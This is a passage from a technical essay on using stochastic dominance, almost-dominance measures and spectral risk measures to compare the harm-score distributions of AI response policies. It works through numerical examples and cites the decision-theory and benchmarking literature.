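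Their main theorem says that, for distributions with equal means, three definitions of "riskier" are equivalent. The first is that spreads of this kind can turn the safer distribution into the riskier one, at least to any desired accuracy. The second is that the riskier one has the same distribution as the safer one plus noise that averages zero whatever the original outcome. The third is that everyone who is averse to risk likes the safer one at least as much as the riskier one. The original proof constructed the spreads incorrectly. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, a comment on the paper, corrected the proof and found that all the conclusions still held. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, gave a more direct way to build the sequence of spreads for lotteries with finitely many prizes.

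The theorem excludes variance, the usual measure of spread. When two policies have the same mean cost, the dominant one cannot have the higher variance, but lower variance does not guarantee dominance. Suppose that one policy has a cost of 0 half the time and 4 otherwise, while another has equally likely costs of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 5. Both average 2, and the second has a much lower variance (1.2 against 4). But its worst cost is 5, so someone who fears costs above 4 would choose the first.

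Being riskier is also different from being more harmful. A policy with a cost of 5 on every response has no spread, but it does far more harm on average than the baseline and does not dominate it. Second-order dominance accounts for both harm and spread, as the comparison between C and the baseline shows. Raising C's worst cost from 7 to 8 adds harm and brings the mean up to the baseline's 2.8. Three spreads then produce exactly the baseline's list: 8 becomes 9 while a 2 becomes 1, 5 becomes 6 while a 1 becomes 0, and a 3 becomes 4 while another 1 becomes 0. Whenever one policy dominates another in second order, added harm and added noise can account for the whole difference.

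Guan and colleagues found a weaker condition that is easier to check when each old response has a matching new one. The original policy dominates the changed one if, for every $x$, the average change in cost is zero or more among responses whose original cost was at least $x$. For example, we can treat C as the original policy and pair its sorted costs with the baseline's. C's three responses with a cost of 1 become less harmful on average, so this pairing fails the older "plus noise" condition, which looks at each original cost separately. But it meets the new condition, because the average change is 2 for C's worst response, 1 for its worst four, 0.1 for all ten, and positive at the other levels too.

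### Reversing the sign

Textbooks usually define second-order dominance for gains. They compare the expected shortfall below each target $t$, $E[\max(t - X, 0)]$, which accumulates outcomes from the low end of the scale, where the bad investments are. If $X$ measures harm instead, the harmless responses are at the low end.

Swapping the names of the two policies converts a first-order dominance result about gains into one about costs, but this doesn't work for second-order dominance. After the swap, the second-order formula tests whether the sum of a policy's $k$ *lowest* costs is no higher than the baseline's, for every $k$. B passes this test despite its catastrophic response, while C, which has the mildest tail, fails at $k = 1$ because its lowest cost is 1 and the baseline's is 0. Both results are the reverse of the correct ones. The swapped formula gives the ranking shared by people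 for whom each further unit of harm matters less than the last.

The textbook formula is for gains, so every cost must be negated before using it. In *Relaxation of Stochastic Dominance Constraints via Optimal Mass Transport*, Dentcheva and Yi (2025) state that $X$ is smaller than $Y$ in the increasing convex order exactly when $-X$ dominates $-Y$ in the second order for gains.

### Which single scores respect the order

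An evaluator who wants one number per policy can use CVaR for any fixed share, since a dominating policy never has the higher CVaR. The same is true of weighted averages of CVaRs, including spectral risk measures. However, a single quantile can be higher for the dominating policy, as Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2002) point out. Suppose one policy always causes 1 unit of harm, and another causes none in 95% of cases and 100 units in the rest. The first policy dominates, but its 90% quantile is 1 and the other's is 0, because the quantile does not depend on how large the harms beyond it are.

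Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean can contradict even first-order dominance, as it did earlier with a weight of 2. Suppose again that one policy always has a cost of 1, while a better one has a cost of 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the standard deviation, the better policy gets the worse score whenever

$$1 - p + \lambda\sqrt{p(1-p)} > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \frac{\lambda^2}{1+\lambda^2}.$$

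Such a $p$ exists for every positive weight, so reducing the weight doesn't remove the problem. At $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.1$, the scores are 1.2 and 1. *Reward-Risk Portfolio Selection and Stochastic Dominance* illustrates the same conflict for mean and variance with what it calls the (μ, σ)-paradox. Nitsure and colleagues, in their work on benchmarking language models, list the standard deviation as inconsistent with the order.

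The semideviation avoids this by counting only departures on the harmful side. Write $\mu$ for the mean, and let $\delta = E[\max(C - \mu, 0)]$. If A dominates the baseline, then $\mu_A + \delta_A \le \mu_0 + \delta_0$, and the proof takes two steps. A's expected excess over the threshold $\mu_A$ is no higher than the baseline's over the same threshold. Raising that threshold from $\mu_A$ to $\mu_0$ lowers the baseline's excess by at most the distance moved. Together,

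$$\delta_A \le E[\max(C_0 - \mu_A, 0)] \le \delta_0 + (\mu_0 - \mu_A).$$

In the two-policy example, the semideviation at $p = 0.1$ is 0.09, so the better policy scores 0.99 and ranks first. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, proved for gains that the result holds for any weight up to 1 and fails for larger ones. They proved the same for the standard semideviation, which is the square root of the average squared departure on the bad side of the mean (above it, for costs).

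They also found cases in which the ordinary standard deviation is acceptable. If both distributions are symmetric, any weight up to 1 is safe. If both are bounded, a small enough weight is safe. They report that in earlier portfolio studies, rankings by mean and variance often came close to second-order dominance. This finding offers little reassurance about harm scores, which tend to have many values near zero and a long tail on one side.

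### Higher orders

Third-order dominance replaces the expected excess over each threshold with the expected squared excess, and order $r$ uses the power $r - 1$. Dentcheva and Yi give a definition for gains that also covers fractional orders. Each order keeps all the rankings of the orders below it and can add more, but the added rankings hold for a narrower group of people. Third-order rankings hold for people whose aversion to risk does not weaken as harm becomes more severe, meaning that the slope of $h$ rises at a rate that never falls. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2001) extend their result on semideviations to these orders in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*. In the running example, however, higher orders add no rankings. Dominance of any order requires that the dominant policy have neither a higher mean nor a higher worst cost, and in each of the three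 unranked pairs, one policy has the lower mean and the other has the lower worst cost.

### Is aversion to risk the right premise?

Second-order dominance allows a policy to do small harms more often if it does large harms less often or less severely. C does this. In sorted order, two costs rise from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 2, while 4 falls to 3, 6 to 5 and 9 to 7. A more extreme example is a policy with a cost of 2.8 on every response, which also dominates the baseline. The only limit is that the mean cost may not rise, so the total increase from small harms may not exceed the total decrease from large ones.

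Some people would reasonably refuse to replace the baseline with C. A children's tutoring service that must withdraw any response that does even slight harm would keep the baseline. Others may think that harm stops increasing above a certain cost. If a response with a cost of 7 already contains working instructions for a weapon, then reducing the worst cost from 9 to 7 achieves nothing. Counting every cost above 7 as 7 lowers the baseline's total to 26 and leaves C's at 27, so the baseline has the lower total.

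A small departure from risk aversion is enough to cause such disagreements. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that only people who are risk-averse or risk-neutral over the whole range always respect the order. Anyone whose attitude to risk changes along the scale will find some spreads harmful and others welcome. Unlike first-order dominance, the second-order ranking depends on how the score spaces out harms. One might therefore blame the disagreement in the ceiling case on the score, since it separates outcomes that are equally bad.

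The premise is easier to defend at the severe end of the scale. Anyone who rejects a second-order ranking must hold that, at some point, a further unit of harm matters less than the one before, which is hard to say to people suffering grave and irreversible harm. People's tendency to gamble to avoid a certain loss is a poor reason to let a developer gamble with harm to others. The premise is more doubtful at the mild end, where the step from no harm to some harm may well matter more than the next step of the same size, especially if the people who bear the new small harms are not the ones spared the large ones.

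Second-order dominance also does not resolve one earlier difficulty. The policy whose only harmful response in a million has a cost of 9.5 still does not dominate the baseline. Dominance requires its tail average to be no higher than the baseline's for every share, and it is higher for shares below about 1.06 in a million. A person who cares only about harm above 9 would therefore prefer the baseline. That preference is an extreme form of risk aversion, and second-order dominance holds only if no risk-averse person prefers the baseline.

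## Measuring how far a comparison falls short of dominance

Dominance either holds or fails. Policy B and the policy that does harm in one response in a million both fail to dominate the baseline, but an evaluator would want to know how different these failures are.

Narrow failures also occur in real data. Light (2026), in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, compared two groups of online sellers, chosen so that one was very likely to dominate the other. The group expected to dominate had the better average on every measure of delivery and customer reviews, but first-order dominance failed because that group did slightly worse in a small part of the distribution of one transit-time measure.

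### The favourable and unfavourable gaps

Sort the costs of a policy and of the baseline, and compare them position by position. The favourable gap adds up the amounts by which the policy's cost lies below the baseline's, and the unfavourable gap adds up the amounts by which it lies above. If the quantile functions are $Q$ for the policy and $Q_0$ for the baseline, the gaps are

$$G_+ = \int_0^1 \max(Q_0(q) - Q(q),\,0)\,dq, \qquad G_- = \int_0^1 \max(Q(q) - Q_0(q),\,0)\,dq.$$

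B's cost is lower than the baseline's at seven of the ten positions, by a total of 12, and higher by 6 at the last position. Each position represents a tenth of the responses, so dividing by ten gives a favourable gap of 1.2 and an unfavourable gap of 0.6.

Two identities connect the gaps to more familiar quantities. At every quantile, subtracting the second integrand from the first leaves $Q_0(q) - Q(q)$, and the average of the quantiles is the mean. Writing $\mu_0$ and $\mu$ for the two mean costs,

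$$G_+ - G_- = \mu_0 - \mu.$$

For B, this is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, the difference between 2.8 and 2.2. Adding the integrands instead gives the absolute difference between the quantiles, so

$$G_+ + G_- = \int_0^1 |Q_0(q) - Q(q)|\,dq = W.$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement that turns one cost distribution into the other. The sorted coupling achieves this minimum. If the two policies have different probabilities of exceeding a cost level $c$, at least that difference in probability has to move across $c$. Integrating the difference over all cost levels gives the area between the two cumulative curves, so no coupling can need less movement than this area. The sorted coupling needs exactly this much, because the area is the same whether we integrate over cost or over quantile. For B, the distance is 1.8.

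Together, the identities give $G_- = (W - (\mu_0 - \mu))/2$. First-order dominance means there is no unfavourable gap, so it holds exactly when the mean improvement equals the Wasserstein distance. A and B both improve on the baseline's mean by 0.6. For A the distance is also 0.6, so all the movement is towards less harm. For B, two thirds of the movement is towards less harm and one third towards more.

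The unfavourable gap is also the smallest average change that would make the policy dominate. To dominate, the policy must have no quantile higher than the baseline's, so each quantile that is higher must fall at least to the baseline's level. For B, lowering the cost of 15 to 9 is enough. Dentcheva and Yi use a distance of this kind, mainly for second-order dominance, in optimisation problems where no available decision dominates the benchmark. They add it to the objective as a penalty, so that the solution balances closeness to dominance against the rest of the objective.

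The favourable gap alone is a poor guide to dominance. B's favourable gap is twice A's, but only A dominates. Chittepu and colleagues, who use this gap in training, note that a positive gap does not prove dominance.

### Almost dominance

Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, proposed tolerating a violation of dominance if it is small relative to the whole difference between two distributions. They were writing about investors, and one of their examples is a choice between a certain dollar and a 99 percent chance of a million dollars. Neither option dominates the other in first or second order, because someone who places no value on money beyond the first dollar would take the certain dollar, though Leshno and Levy doubted that anybody would choose that way.

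Their measure is the violation share,

$$v = \frac{G_-}{G_+ + G_-}.$$

A policy almost dominates the baseline if $v$ is at most a limit that the evaluator sets below one half. The share $v$ is about one in a hundred million for the gamble on a million dollars and 1/3 for B.

The share also determines who would agree with the ranking. Let $h(c)$ again be how bad a person considers a cost of $c$. The slope $h'(c)$ is then that person's marginal concern, meaning how much worse one further unit of harm makes things at that point on the scale. Averages of $h$ depend on how often costs exceed each level, so the baseline's average minus the policy's is

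$$E[h(C_0)] - E[h(C)] = \int h'(c)\,\big[P(C_0 > c) - P(C > c)\big]\,dc.$$

The bracket is positive where the policy has the advantage and negative where it has the disadvantage, and these areas are $G_+$ and $G_-$. Suppose that marginal concern is never below $m$ or above $M$. In the worst case for the policy, it equals $m$ wherever the policy does better and $M$ wherever it does worse. The difference is therefore at least $mG_+ - MG_-$, which cannot be negative if

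$$\frac{M}{m} \le \frac{G_+}{G_-} = \frac{1}{v} - 1.$$

For B the limit is 2, so everyone whose marginal concern for harm varies by at most a factor of two over the range of costs the policies produce agrees that B is at least as good as the baseline. The limit cannot be higher. Someone who counts each unit above 9 twice gives B an average of 2.8, the same as the baseline, and someone who counts each of those units three times gives B an average of 3.4 and prefers the baseline.

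The policy that does harm in one response in a million exceeds the baseline's worst cost by 0.5 in those responses, and its cost is almost 2.8 lower on average in the rest. Its violation share is therefore about 1.8 in ten million. The factor is about 5.6 million, and hardly anyone's concern for harm varies that much.

The limit is one half because, by the first identity, a share below one half means that the favourable gap is larger than the unfavourable one, so the mean cost is lower. As the limit approaches one half, the permitted factor approaches 1 and only risk-neutral people remain in the group that must agree. Song and Sun (2025) point out in *Almost Dominance* that reversing a comparison turns a share of $v$ into $1 - v$. At a limit of exactly one half, one of the two policies therefore always "almost dominates" the other, but this means only that its mean cost is no higher.

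Any stricter limit excludes some ordinary preferences. If marginal concern drops to zero anywhere, the ratio $M/m$ is infinite, which rules out people who think that harm stops increasing above 7. It also rules out anyone who judges each harm by the square of its cost, since the slope of $c^2$ is zero at zero. Such a person would keep the baseline, because the squared cost averages 24 under B and 15.2 under the baseline. For gains, Leshno and Levy's condition excludes logarithmic and power utilities, because under them the value of an extra dollar becomes infinite as wealth approaches zero.

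### The smallest tolerance

Light measures the same shortfall as a rate of compensation. The tolerance is the amount of unfavourable gap that one may accept for each unit of favourable gap. The smallest tolerance at which a policy passes is

$$\gamma^* = \frac{G_-}{G_+} = \frac{W - (\mu_0 - \mu)}{W + (\mu_0 - \mu)}.$$

B's tolerance is (1.8 − 0.6)/(1.8 + 0.6) = 0.5. A tolerance of 0 requires first-order dominance, a tolerance of 1 requires only that the mean be no higher, and if the mean is higher, no tolerance is enough. B's violation share of 1/3 and its tolerance of 0.5 are the same measurement on different scales, so readers need to know which scale a reported value uses. The reciprocal of the tolerance is the factor by which marginal concern may vary.

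Light's version also works when an evaluator scores several kinds of harm separately. Suppose a new policy lowers the privacy harm score of every response by 1 and raises the medical harm score by 0.2. With equal weights, the smallest tolerance is 0.2, so the ranking holds for everyone who thinks a unit of medical harm is at most five times as bad as a unit of privacy harm. Exact dominance would reject the policy for any increase in medical harm.

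Tolerances are also more stable than exact dominance. Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, cite a proof that, when outcomes are bounded, an arbitrarily small change to one distribution can destroy dominance. Policy A would stop dominating if one response in a million had a cost of 9.5. They prove that such small changes have only a small effect on the smallest tolerance. If a change moves A's costs by 0.006 on average, which is 1 percent of its mean improvement, the tolerance rises from 0 to at most 0.01. This stability matters when distributions are estimated from samples, because small errors are then unavoidable.

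No single number can give the sizes of both gaps. B would have the same violation share if both gaps were a thousand times smaller, though the choice between the policies would then hardly matter. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral, 2024) therefore uses two numbers, the mean difference and the Wasserstein distance. For B these are 0.6 and 1.8, which together determine both gaps.

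### Squared gaps can reverse the verdict

To compare language models, Nitsure and colleagues square the difference at each quantile and then add up the squares. B's favourable differences then contribute 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 24, and its one unfavourable difference contributes 36. The violation share becomes 36/60 = 0.6, so B fails at any limit up to one half, and the baseline almost dominates B instead.

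The table gives both versions for all six pairs of example policies. Each row shows how close the first policy named comes to dominating the second.

| Comparison | Favourable gap | Unfavourable gap | Violation share | Smallest tolerance | Share with squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over baseline | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A over C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| B over baseline | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
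| B over C | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| C over baseline | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| A over B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

Without squaring, B comes closer than C to dominating the baseline. Squaring reverses this because it gives extra weight to large differences. B's disadvantage is a single difference of 6, while C's differences from the baseline are never more than 2.

Nitsure and colleagues avoid fixing a limit when they rank many models. They average each model's violation shares against all the other models and rank the model with the lowest average first. For the four example policies, this gives the order A, B, C, baseline with plain gaps and A, C, baseline, B with squared gaps. Squaring the gaps moves B from second place to last, below the baseline it was supposed to improve on.

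The second-order version of this measure squares the differences between running totals of the quantiles, starting from the worst outcomes. B's share is then about 0.22, well below the threshold of one half, so B passes. B's lower mean affects the running totals through most of the range, which outweighs its bad tail. A report that B "almost dominates" therefore tells readers very little unless it names the formula.

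Squaring penalises B's catastrophe, but it is not necessarily the more cautious choice, because the squared measure depends on the size of a difference and not on where the difference lies. A rise from 0 to 6 counts as much as one from 9 to 15, and a single large improvement can outweigh many small deteriorations. Squared shares also lack the simple interpretation in terms of who agrees.

Two updates to a policy can each stay within a limit on the squared violation share while their combination exceeds it. Müller and Wiesel illustrate this with an example, restated here in costs. The first update raises the cost of the worst 1 percent of responses by 1 and lowers the cost of another 10 percent by 1, so its share is 0.01/0.11, or 1/11. The second raises the cost of the same worst 1 percent by another 1 and lowers the cost of a different 10 percent by 1, so its share is also 1/11. Over both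 updates, the cost of the worst responses rises by 2, which squares to 4, and the share is 0.04/0.24, or 1/6. With a limit of 1/10, each update passes but the combination fails. A developer who compared each new version only with the previous one could therefore drift away from the original baseline.

Plain gaps do not have this problem, because unfavourable gaps from successive changes can at most add up and mean improvements add up exactly, so a limit that holds at every step also holds for the whole sequence. Müller and Wiesel note that the problem also affects ratios for several measures at once, such as the one in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024). They accept that such ratios are useful for measuring distance from dominance, but they do not accept that a fixed limit on one gives a sound ordering for decisions.

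### Orders between first and second order

Almost dominance limits how much marginal concern may vary in either direction. Second-order dominance allows marginal concern to rise at any rate as harm becomes more severe, but never to fall. Müller, Scarsini, Tsetlin and Winkler relaxed the condition that it never fall in *Between First- and Second-Order Stochastic Dominance* (2017), because people are mostly averse to risk but cannot be sure they would dislike every risk, for example when they are trying to reach a target. A developer who must report every response whose harm exceeds a certain level has a target of this kind.

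In terms of cost, their condition for a parameter $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 is

$$h'(c_2) \ge \gamma\,h'(c_1) \quad \text{whenever } c_2 \ge c_1.$$

Marginal concern at a higher cost must be at least $\gamma$ times marginal concern at any lower cost. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives first-order dominance, and $\gamma = 1$ gives second-order dominance. A policy passes the test if, for every cost threshold, the part of the unfavourable gap above the threshold is at most $\gamma$ times the part of the favourable gap above it.

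Policy C is better than the baseline only at costs above 3 and worse only at costs below 2. Adding up the gaps from the highest cost downwards therefore includes the whole favourable gap of 0.4 before any of the unfavourable gap of 0.3, and C passes for every $\gamma$ of at least 0.75. For B, the unfavourable gap comes first, between costs of 9 and 15, with no favourable gap above it to offset it, so B fails for every $\gamma$. Almost dominance with plain gaps favours B over C as a replacement for the baseline, while these orders favour C because they depend on where on the cost scale the harm increases.

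Other rules also lie between the two orders, and Mao, Wang and Zhao (2026) stress that no single rule is the right one, since each rests on a different condition on preferences. The 2017 family limits the total fall in marginal concern. *Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance* limits how fast it may fall at each point. For C, the permitted rate is about 5 percent per unit of cost. A person whose marginal concern fell by a quarter in a single drop would belong to the group that must agree under the 2017 rule with $\gamma = 0.75$, but not under the rule about rates. Someone whose marginal concern fell by 5 percent per unit from 0 to 9 would belong only under the rule about rates.

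One can also tolerate small violations of second-order dominance. Leshno and Levy proposed a rule for this, but *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gave a counterexample to their main theorem about the rule and corrected the definition. A later variant, in *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers*, excludes extremely risk-averse people, such as those who would reject the one-in-a-million policy.

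### When the small violation is the catastrophe

The violation share depends on how large a violation is, but not on where in the cost distribution it occurs. B's whole violation comes from the one response with a cost of 15, and its improvements are all at positions where the baseline's cost was 6 or less. If the comparison was meant to help avoid responses like that one, a rule that classifies B as almost dominant is unsuitable.

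Reducing mild harms can even offset a worse catastrophe. If B's developers eliminated the harm from its other nine responses, the favourable gap would grow to 1.9, and the worst cost could rise from 15 to 18.5 without changing the violation share.

Leshno and Levy mainly answer that the people who would object are too unusual to matter. They concede that they cannot prove such people don't exist, and that the limit on the violation share is subjective. They suggest finding the limit by experiment, by offering people a gamble with a small violation, raising the top prize until 95 percent choose the gamble, and calculating the violation share at that point.

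Leshno and Levy's example of stocks and bonds shows that which preferences count as "unusual" is a matter of judgement. The violation share of stocks over bonds shrinks towards zero as the investment period gets longer, which they take to support the common advice that long-term investors should hold more stocks. But an investor with a power utility, which economists routinely use, will prefer bonds over any number of periods if they prefer them over one. Leshno and Levy regard this investor as extreme and admit that the judgement is "rather subjective". "Most" decision-makers in their title therefore means those who satisfy a condition on marginal utility, not a counted majority of people.

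The answer is even weaker when the outcomes are harms to others, because an investor with odd preferences can ignore the advice, but the person who receives B's worst response has no such choice. Anyone who thinks a unit of harm above 9 matters three times as much as a unit below it would also reject B, and that view isn't odd.

Tarsney's defence of first-order dominance gives a better answer, which is that the score should already include everything that matters about an outcome. If an evaluator thinks the response with a cost of 15 should have a cost of 30, the unfavourable gap becomes 2.1, B's mean rises above the baseline's, and B fails at every permitted limit. But this again depends on the cost model, specifically on how it scores high-cost responses, of which it has probably seen the fewest examples.

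The measure is most useful when the evaluator reports the factor and lets readers judge whether it is large enough. Suppose a policy does no harm except for one response in a million, which has a cost of 1,000. The policy is better than the baseline for everyone whose marginal concern varies by less than a factor of about 2,800. Some readers will think the catastrophe matters more than that limit allows, and they can reject the ranking. For B the factor is only 2, so the ranking is fragile. Evaluators who accept no limit on how much more severe harm can matter than mild harm need a rule that treats the tail differently. Such a rule could start from the worst costs, as the intermediate orders do, or give more weight to the gaps at the worst quantiles.

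## Weighting some quantiles more than others

In the unweighted unfavourable gap, a rise from 9 to 15 in one response counts as much as a rise of 1 in each of six mild responses. An evaluator who thinks the worst responses should count for more can multiply each quantile by a weight before adding up the results. Each policy then has a single score, and the weights show how much each part of the distribution matters.

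### Spectral risk measures

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the quantiles of cost,

$$\rho_w(C) = \int_0^1 w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq,$$

whose weights satisfy three conditions: they are never negative, they average 1, and they never fall as $q$ rises. The idea comes from Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, which appeared in a journal the next year as *Spectral measures of risk*. Acerbi's formulas concern profits, so the bad outcomes are at the low end and the weights decrease. Dowd and Cotter (2011), in *Exponential Spectral Risk Measures*, restate the conditions for losses, which is the form needed here.

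A negative weight would let a policy improve its score by doing more harm. Weights that average 1 keep the score on the scale of the costs, so a policy that always has a cost of 5 scores 5. The third condition, that weights never decrease as the quantile rises, keeps the score from rewarding risk. If the weight were lower at the 0.9 quantile than at the median, a mean-preserving spread that moved cost from responses near the median to responses near the 0.9 quantile would lower the score.

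Acerbi gives a different reason, based on adding risks together. Suppose a product has two components and a fair coin decides the harm from each.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 0 | 2 |
| Second component | 1 | 0 |
| Both together | 1 | 2 |

If the better half of outcomes has a weight of 0.7 in the average and the worse half 0.3, the components score 0.6 and 0.3, but the whole product scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3, which is more than their total of 0.9. A risk measure is subadditive if this never happens, and subadditivity is one of the conditions for coherence that Artzner and colleagues set out in 1999. Acerbi proves that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent if and only if its weights meet all three conditions. An evaluator who compares policies on one harm score seldom adds two sources of harm, so the argument about spreading harm is probably more relevant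 to safety than the one about subadditivity.

### Six choices of weight

Chittepu and colleagues list the most commonly used weights. In the table, $\lambda$ is a positive number that controls how steeply the weights rise, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Measure | Weight at quantile $q$ |
|---|---|
| Mean | $1$ |
| CVaR of the worst share $s$ | $1/s$ if $q \ge 1-s$, otherwise $0$ |
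| Linear | $2q$ |
| Exponential | $\lambda e^{\lambda q}/(e^{\lambda}-1)$ |
| Power | $(1+\lambda)\,q^{\lambda}$ |
| Wang | $\exp\!\big(\lambda\,\Phi^{-1}(q)-\lambda^2/2\big)$ |

The last entry differs from the formula Chittepu and colleagues print, $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\lambda)/(1-\Phi(\lambda))$. At their setting of $\lambda = 0.7$, those weights average about 2.85 instead of 1. Rescaling them to average 1 would produce a valid spectral risk measure, but not Wang's, because the rescaled weights never exceed about 1.45, while Wang's rise without limit towards the worst outcome. Wang's measure replaces each probability $u$ of exceeding a cost level with the larger probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(u)+\lambda)$, and differentiating this gives the weight in the table.

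With ten equally likely responses, each response gets the integral of the weight over its tenth. Linear weights give 0.01 to the lowest cost, 0.03 to the next, and so on up to 0.19 for the highest, so the baseline scores

$$0.05\cdot 1 + 0.07\cdot 1 + 0.09\cdot 2 + 0.11\cdot 2 + 0.13\cdot 3 + 0.15\cdot 4 + 0.17\cdot 6 + 0.19\cdot 9 = 4.24.$$

The next table does the same for every policy and measure, with the values of $\lambda$ that Chittepu and colleagues chose.

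| Measure | Weight on worst response | Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 2.80 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.70 |
| Linear | 0.19 | 4.24 | 3.46 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Exponential, $\lambda = 3$ | 0.27 | 4.96 | 4.13 | 5.19 | 4.15 |
| Power, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.27 | 5.16 | 4.29 | 5.27 | 4.28 |
| Wang, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 0.28 | 4.74 | 3.95 | 5.14 | 4.01 |
| CVaR of worst tenth | 1.00 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 7 |

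Policy B is safer than the baseline by the linear measure (3.90 against 4.24) and much more dangerous by the CVaR of the worst tenth (15 against 9). Both measures meet all three conditions. The linear weights rise so gradually that the worst response counts only 12 percent more than the second worst, so B's improvements elsewhere outweigh its catastrophic worst response.

Power weights have a concrete meaning that makes this reversal easier to understand. If someone draws $K$ independent responses, the worst of them has an expected cost of

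$$\int_0^1 Q(q)\,K q^{K-1}\,dq,$$

because $Kq^{K-1}$ is the density of the largest of $K$ uniform draws. This is the power measure with $\lambda = K-1$, and the linear measure is the case $K = 2$. So B is safer than the baseline if a user samples two responses and acts on the more harmful one, but not if the user samples three. The draws here come from the pooled distribution, with a new prompt each time. Someone who repeats a single dangerous prompt faces that prompt's own distribution, which may be much worse.

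*Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same link between sorted samples and quantile weights but treats the weights as a free choice. Its training method can target the worst outcomes, the median or the best of several attempts. Rewarding the best attempt makes sense for the paper's mathematics problems, where one correct solution may be enough. Using the same weights for harm would put most weight on the least harmful response. This violates the third condition, and a harmless response does not undo a harmful one that somebody has already used.

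CVaR only just meets the condition. Dowd and Cotter point out that it is neutral about risk inside the tail. The responses in the worst fifth of the baseline have costs of 6 and 9, which give a CVaR of 7.5, and two costs of 7.5 would give the same CVaR. CVaR also ignores every response outside the chosen share. Exponential weights have neither feature, because they are positive everywhere and rise throughout. Dowd and Cotter calculate that for losses with a standard normal distribution, whose mean is 0, the exponential measure is 0.28 at $\lambda = 1$, 1.08 at $\lambda = 5$ and 1.95 at $\lambda = 25$.

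### Why a single quantile does not qualify

A single quantile, or value at risk, puts all its weight at one point. The weight is an infinite spike at, say, $q = 0.9$, and drops to zero immediately beyond it, which violates the third condition just where the worst outcomes begin. Acerbi calls it perhaps the least appropriate measure of this type, because an investor who uses it cares about the threshold of the worst losses but neglects the losses themselves.

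In the running example, the 0.9 quantile is 6 for the baseline, 5 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C. By this measure, B is the safest of the four policies.

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that value at risk is not a spectral risk measure, but they keep it as an option for training and smooth its spike into a bell curve. The smoothed weights decrease from the peak at 0.9 to the worst outcome, so the objection still applies, though less severely.

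### When every spectral risk measure agrees

In the table, A and C score lower than the baseline in every row, and A never scores higher than B. These are the three pairs that second-order dominance ranks, and the match reflects a general result. For costs with finite means, A scores no higher than the baseline on *every* spectral risk measure for which the scores exist if and only if A dominates the baseline in second order.

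One half of the proof follows directly from the fact that CVaR is a spectral risk measure for every share $s$. If A is no worse on all spectral measures, its CVaR is no higher for any share, which is the definition of second-order dominance.

The other half uses the condition that weights never fall. Any such weight function is a stack of blocks, each of which starts at some quantile and extends to the worst outcome. Each block is a multiple of the CVaR weight for the share it covers. Every spectral risk measure is therefore an average of CVaRs for different shares, which is how Acerbi first constructed the measures. If A's CVaR is no higher for any share, no average of its CVaRs can be higher either. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (van Beesten, 2024) gives the general formula for converting weights on quantiles into weights on CVaRs and back.

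For ten responses, the linear weights consist of a bottom layer of 0.01 under all ten responses and nine further layers of 0.02, each one response narrower than the last. This gives

$$\rho_{\text{linear}} = 0.1\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1} + \sum_{k=1}^{9} 0.02\,k\;\mathrm{CVaR}_{k/10}.$$

The CVaR of the worst tenth gets only 2 percent of the total weight. B's CVaR is higher than the baseline's for the worst one, two and three tenths, and lower for all the wider shares. The first three together get 12 percent of the weight, and the wider shares get the other 88 percent. The linear measure is therefore a legitimate spectral measure that puts little weight on the outcomes where B is dangerous.

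Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti (2019), in *Distorted stochastic dominance*, prove a version of the agreement theorem within a wider family of results. They credit Wang and Young (1998) with showing that measures of this kind respect the ordering. Lando and Bertoli-Barsotti treat larger outcomes as better, so they describe the version for rising weights as suited to risk-loving people. When outcomes are costs, the same mathematics describes risk-averse people.

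The theorem implies that one measure on which B scores worse than the baseline is enough to rule out dominance, but A's better scores on six measures do not establish it, since an untested seventh might reverse the ranking. For example, A scores better than C on the mean, linear, exponential and Wang measures, but C scores slightly better on the power measure and clearly better on the CVaR of the worst tenth. To cover every spectral measure, an evaluator has to compare the CVaR for every share.

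### Weighted gaps

Weights can also go into the gaps between a policy and the baseline. The weighted favourable and unfavourable gaps are

$$G_+^w = \int_0^1 w(q)\max(Q_0(q)-Q(q),0)\,dq, \qquad G_-^w = \int_0^1 w(q)\max(Q(q)-Q_0(q),0)\,dq.$$

At each quantile, the two integrands still differ by $Q_0(q)-Q(q)$, now multiplied by the weight, so

$$G_+^w - G_-^w = \int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_0(q)-Q(q)\big)\,dq = \rho_w(C_0) - \rho_w(C).$$

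The favourable gap minus the unfavourable gap equals the reduction in the corresponding risk measure. With equal weights, this is the earlier identity for the means. The derivation does not require the weights to rise, so the identity also holds for a smoothed quantile.

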